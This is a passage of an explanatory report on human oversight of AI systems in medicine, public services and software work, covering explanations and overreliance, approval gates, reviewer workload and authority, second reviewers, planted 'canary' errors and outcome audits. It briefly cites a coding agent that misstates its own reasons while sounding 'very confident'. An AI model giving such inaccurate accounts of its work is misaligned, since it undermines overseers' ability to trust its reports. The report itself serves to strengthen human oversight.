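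Those questions may have worked better because an assumption gives people something definite to check. A doctor who reads "this plan assumes the patient has not travelled recently" knows what to ask next. But GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the questions about their assumptions, and an AI that overlooks travel when planning the tests may overlook it again when writing the questions. A hospital would do better to have clinicians write the questions for dangerous conditions.

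### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Explanations are the most common remedy for overreliance, but the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some had no AI, while the others saw GPT-4's output as a single answer, as five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or as one answer with step-by-step reasoning.

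| | Answer only | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' gain over having no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| AI's leading diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong leading diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically reliable. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify the AI's errors. The last row only partly supports this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong answers about as often as those who saw only the answer. Some of the gain probably came from the AI being right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit.

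The ranked-list result is more striking, although the AI's leading diagnosis was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians see five named options as a complete set and stop considering others. The Berlin students benefited from a list that contained the right diagnosis, but their list was alphabetical and did not mark any diagnosis as the most likely. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so in this experiment the radiologists lost more accuracy by rejecting its right answers than they gained by correcting its wrong ones.

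Explanations affect beginners differently from experts. In the skin study, explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations would help laypeople on average only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a wrong answer came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xuhai Xu, who led the study, told Columbia DBMI that an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, while someone less experienced may treat it as part of the evidence.

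Transparency may also make people feel less responsible for checking. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants then saw an AI's answer, which was deliberately wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw how each feature of the car had influenced that answer.

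People who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with switching more often from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Among people with similar levels of both attitudes, those who found the AI more transparent made this switch less often, but this difference was smaller than the increase associated with the two attitudes.

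The finding is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not how people felt about them. The explanations made the AI seem only slightly more transparent and had no clear direct link with wrong switches. People inclined to trust software may simply rate it as both transparent and competent. Participants who found the AI more transparent also made more useful switches. The experiment supports testing explanations before relying on them, but not removing them.

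Much of this evidence is consistent with five earlier experiments with 731 people, summarised in *AI Watchdog*. In those experiments, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. A doctor can check a link from "ankles swollen" to the patient's own words in seconds, whereas three paragraphs about heart failure take longer to read and may contain nothing the doctor can verify. However, when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked an agent's claims to the record of its work, reviewers became faster and more confident but no more accurate.

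EDPS notes that explanations tend to show how a system handles routine cases, while oversight matters most in unusual ones. For decisions that people struggle to judge independently, such as credit scores, it sees advantages in models simple enough to read directly, like a short set of rules, though these may be less accurate. A readable model would also let a doctor see that the platform has no rule about travel, which no explanation of the heart-failure diagnosis would reveal.

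### Showing what the platform left out

The third clinic's platform could show what it left out. Beneath the two diagnoses, the screen might read "clot in the lung: 4%, normally hidden" and "not asked: recent travel, leg pain". The doctor could act on either of these two lines. Listing every rejected diagnosis would make the clot hard to spot among dozens of unlikely ones, so designers could show only those that would be dangerous to miss.

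The EDPS recommends showing confidence scores, but neither these nor a queue ordered by confidence helps when a wrong answer has a high score. A developer interviewed for a study of coding agents complained that his agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and "very confident".

Systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review, which a buyer who compares only accuracy would miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. The system that needed fewer reviews may have been better at identifying its own doubtful cases.

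### Which steps should wait for approval?

An approval gate stops the software until a person agrees to the next step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But the number of steps is a poor guide to where gates belong, because a single deletion may need careful approval while ten harmless searches may need none.

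Suppose an agent gets 1% of a certain kind of action wrong and its user would catch 60% of those mistakes. If a mistake takes ten minutes to repair, asking for approval saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × 10 minutes, or just under four seconds, per action. Answering the prompt probably takes longer than that. If the repair takes three working days (1,440 minutes), asking saves more than eight minutes per action, which is enough time for a proper check. Removing prompts for actions whose mistakes are quick to repair also leaves the user with more attention for the others.

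| Action | Can someone undo it? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has saved versions | Easily | Review the finished work |
| Order a routine blood test | No, but it does little harm | One click |
| Send customer data to another company | No | Separate approval, showing the data and the recipient |
| Delete a database with no backup | No | Approval by two people |
| Send a breathless patient home | Only if she comes back in time | Doctor confirms having considered other dangerous causes |

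The last row is included because gates usually activate when the software proposes an action. The platform's worst mistake with the breathless woman is failing to propose a test, which triggers no prompt. Designers can address this by placing a gate before a case closes.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related changes so that a user can judge a complete piece of work, and letting machines check properties that need no judgement. Cheng and Cheng propose keeping the approval rules in a separate system shared by all of an organisation's agents. The rules would specify when to ask for approval, whom to ask, what kind of answer is needed and which channel to use. A large payment could then go to a manager and a legal question to a compliance officer, rather than both going to whoever started the agent. They have not tested this design on users. Central rules would be easier to audit,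 but a mistake in one would affect every agent.

### Control before the agent starts

Gates only matter once the software is running, but people who use agents every day do much of their oversight before then. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, most with at least seven years of programming experience. Some kept lists of things the agent must never delete, or a file of standing instructions about the project. Many drafted a plan with the agent, split the work into pieces small enough to test separately, or wrote the crucial lines of code themselves.

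The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When an agent went wrong partway through, correcting it often failed, so some developers stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. They discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight, and they found it hard. One had trouble changing even a font size because he had not written the code. After each correction, developers felt they had to check everything again in case the agent had altered something else.

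Preparation therefore reduces the amount of review without replacing it, and specifying a task can take a developer longer than doing it. Some of the developers' shortcuts were risky. One developer ran the same request through two agents and had more confidence when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. People who leave an agent running for a whole day may need to watch it more closely.

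A hospital could prepare in the same way before the third clinic switches on its platform. The doctors could read the questionnaire, add questions about travel and leg pain, and decide which diagnoses the platform must never hide. An hour of this work would help protect later patients, including those whose doctor is tired.

### Time and authority

Preparation does not help a reviewer who has 96 seconds per case. An employer can cap each reviewer's daily cases by timing careful reviews and dividing the working day by the time they take. Under such a cap, the 300 daily proposals in the earlier example would need nearly four reviewers instead of one. EDPS notes that the right time depends on the question. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving is quicker than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law. A cap based on the average case would leave too little time for hard cases,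 so reviewers should be able to put a case aside without losing credit for the day.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. Rotation can include periods of unaided work, which may help preserve skill. These measures follow from the evidence that attention fades during monitoring. However, a caseworker who takes over halfway through a case has to learn its history, and a small hospital may have only one person qualified to read a particular scan.

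Reviewers also need authority they can use. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories to decide how much help each would get. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices based on mismatched income records, staff could also have stopped wrong notices, but their targets rewarded them for the number issued.

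These cases show how formal authority fails, but they do not test a remedy. EDPS recommends that staff be able to override without fearing consequences, and that investigations of failures first examine the alerts, procedures and workload, not the employee closest to the failure. Mitchell and colleagues would remove output targets that discourage scrutiny and keep the reviewer's role separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. An employer could also require the same paperwork for approving a proposal as for rejecting it. Protection from consequences should cover reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong, but need not cover careless ones.

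Authority to stop the system is different from authority to override it. A doctor who discovers that the questionnaire omits travel can override one patient's plan, but the next patient will get the same questionnaire. If the doctor can suspend the platform's handling of breathlessness until somebody fixes it, the discovery also protects later patients. If it turns out to be a false alarm, suspending one type of case is less disruptive than shutting down the whole platform.

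### Adding a second reviewer

For important decisions, the EDPS suggests the "four-eyes principle", under which two people review the same case. The second person can check the first one's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answer, which better protects against one copying the other.

How the organisation handles disagreement between reviewers matters as much as adding the extra reviewer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, each reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and overrides 2% of the right ones, and the reviewers' errors are independent.

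| Arrangement | Errors left |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 39 |
| Two reviewers, and either can override | 46 |
| Two reviewers, and a third person settles disagreements correctly every time | 8 |
| Two reviewers, and the third person is right four times in five | 21 |

If either reviewer can override alone, they catch more wrong proposals but also wrongly override nearly twice as many right ones, and total errors rise. Having a third person settle the disagreements, of which there would be about 61, works better but takes about 2,060 reviews instead of 1,000. The extra reviews may be worthwhile for cancer diagnoses or military targets, where a missed error does far more harm than an added review. If both reviewers see the same incomplete summary, their errors will not be independent and the benefit will shrink.

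### Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes

An organisation needs to test these measures on its own staff. The rejection rate is the easiest statistic to collect, but it doesn't measure how well reviewers catch errors. If Ada and Ben each review 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong, and each rejects 50, their rejection rates are both 5%, even if Ada caught more of the wrong proposals than Ben.

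| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 40 | 5 |
| Right proposals rejected | 10 | 45 |
| Errors left, if each wrong rejection adds one | 20 | 90 |

A manager who sees only the first row would think them equally careful, but Ben leaves more errors than there would be with no review. According to an external audit cited by EDPS, police in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Like the 93% approval rate for Claude Code, that figure does not show how carefully anyone checked.

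Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for changes in behaviour, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. These changes are useful warnings but weak evidence, because people also get faster as they learn. Employers could misuse such records to monitor staff, and reviewers who know the software times them can leave a case open while they do something else.

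People can check an AI's work carefully and still miss its faults if they run the wrong checks. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent wrote code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. People carried out extra checks in more than 91% of cases, so a log of their activity would have made them look diligent. But only 50% of cases in the first round and 63% in the second included a check relevant to the task. Many of the other checks, such as running the supplied example again, could not have revealed the fault. By the published counts, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

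### Planting known errors

A more direct test is to insert known mistakes and see whether reviewers catch them. In airport security, threat image projection software adds a fictional weapon or bomb to a bag's X-ray image at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns immediately whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends the method both to keep reviewers alert and to measure their performance, but gives no figures for how much it helps. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest using a missed one to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

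If a manager planted 20 errors in each queue, Ada might catch 16 and Ben two, and that test would be enough to tell them apart. But estimating one person's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 92 planted errors if the rate is near 60%. At one planted error in every 50 cases, a reviewer who handles 80 cases a day would need about 58 working days to see that many. Team results take less time to collect and are less likely to be used to punish individuals.

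Errors planted to test reviewers must never reach a real patient or claimant. A hospital can use altered past cases and have the software block any order that follows from them. This works for remote approvals but is harder in a clinic, where the test would need a fake patient. The errors also have to resemble the ones that matter, because reviewers who learn to spot a wildly wrong dose may not notice a missing question. To test that, the hospital could take the case of a past patient who had a clot, remove the clot from the platform's list of possible diagnoses and see whether reviewers look for it.

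An organisation can use blind re-review to estimate how often reviewers reject good proposals, which planted errors do not show. Another expert decides the case without seeing the platform's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose a reviewer has the 60% catch rate and 2% wrong-override rate from the earlier example. Out of 1,000 cases, they reject 49, including 19 good proposals, and approve 951, including 20 wrong ones. A random sample of 100 cases would contain only about five rejections and two missed errors. The organisation would learn more by re-reviewing all 49 rejections and a random 200 approvals, which would contain about four missed errors.

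The second expert needs the original record, and ideally access to the patient. If both people read only a summary that omits the flight, neither will learn about it. The EDPS adds that samples should cover different groups of people and include more of the high-risk cases. It also warns that a check after the decision may come too late for the person concerned.

Outcome audits can find errors that everyone missed at the time. The third clinic could identify every patient who filled in the breathlessness questionnaire and was diagnosed with a clot within three months, then review the platform's questions and what the doctor did. An insurer could study successful appeals, and an employer could compare how often the platform and its reviewers selected men and women. These audits are slow, and they are incomplete because some patients will go to another hospital and a bank never finds out whether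 an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

### Will people switch the friction off?

Most of these measures slow work down, so busy people may avoid them. Answering a 30-second question on each of 300 proposals takes two and a half hours. Ghosh and colleagues note that people in the 2021 experiments often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Penda Health had to relax its alerts about missing history, and programmers approve most of their agents' requests or stop requiring approval.

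The objection is strongest against friction applied equally to every case. If the same question appears on only the most dangerous tenth of proposals, it takes 15 minutes a day. Well-chosen friction may also take less time and effort than people fear. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance without adding mental effort, and Penda's software did not lengthen the typical consultation. Penda's officers also resolved more red alerts after they received coaching, so how staff respond to interruptions depends partly on their employer's support.

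The question's effect after months of use is less certain. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment spent about an hour on five tasks, which is too short for people to start clicking through a question out of habit. An organisation could find out by continuing to plant errors and checking whether people catch fewer of them as the question becomes familiar.

Mitchell and colleagues note that breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and audits can still work when a reviewer's judgement in the moment is poor. A tired reviewer cannot dismiss these safeguards with a click, but a manager can cancel them. The hours saved would appear in that month's figures, while the missed clots might not be found until the next outcome audit.
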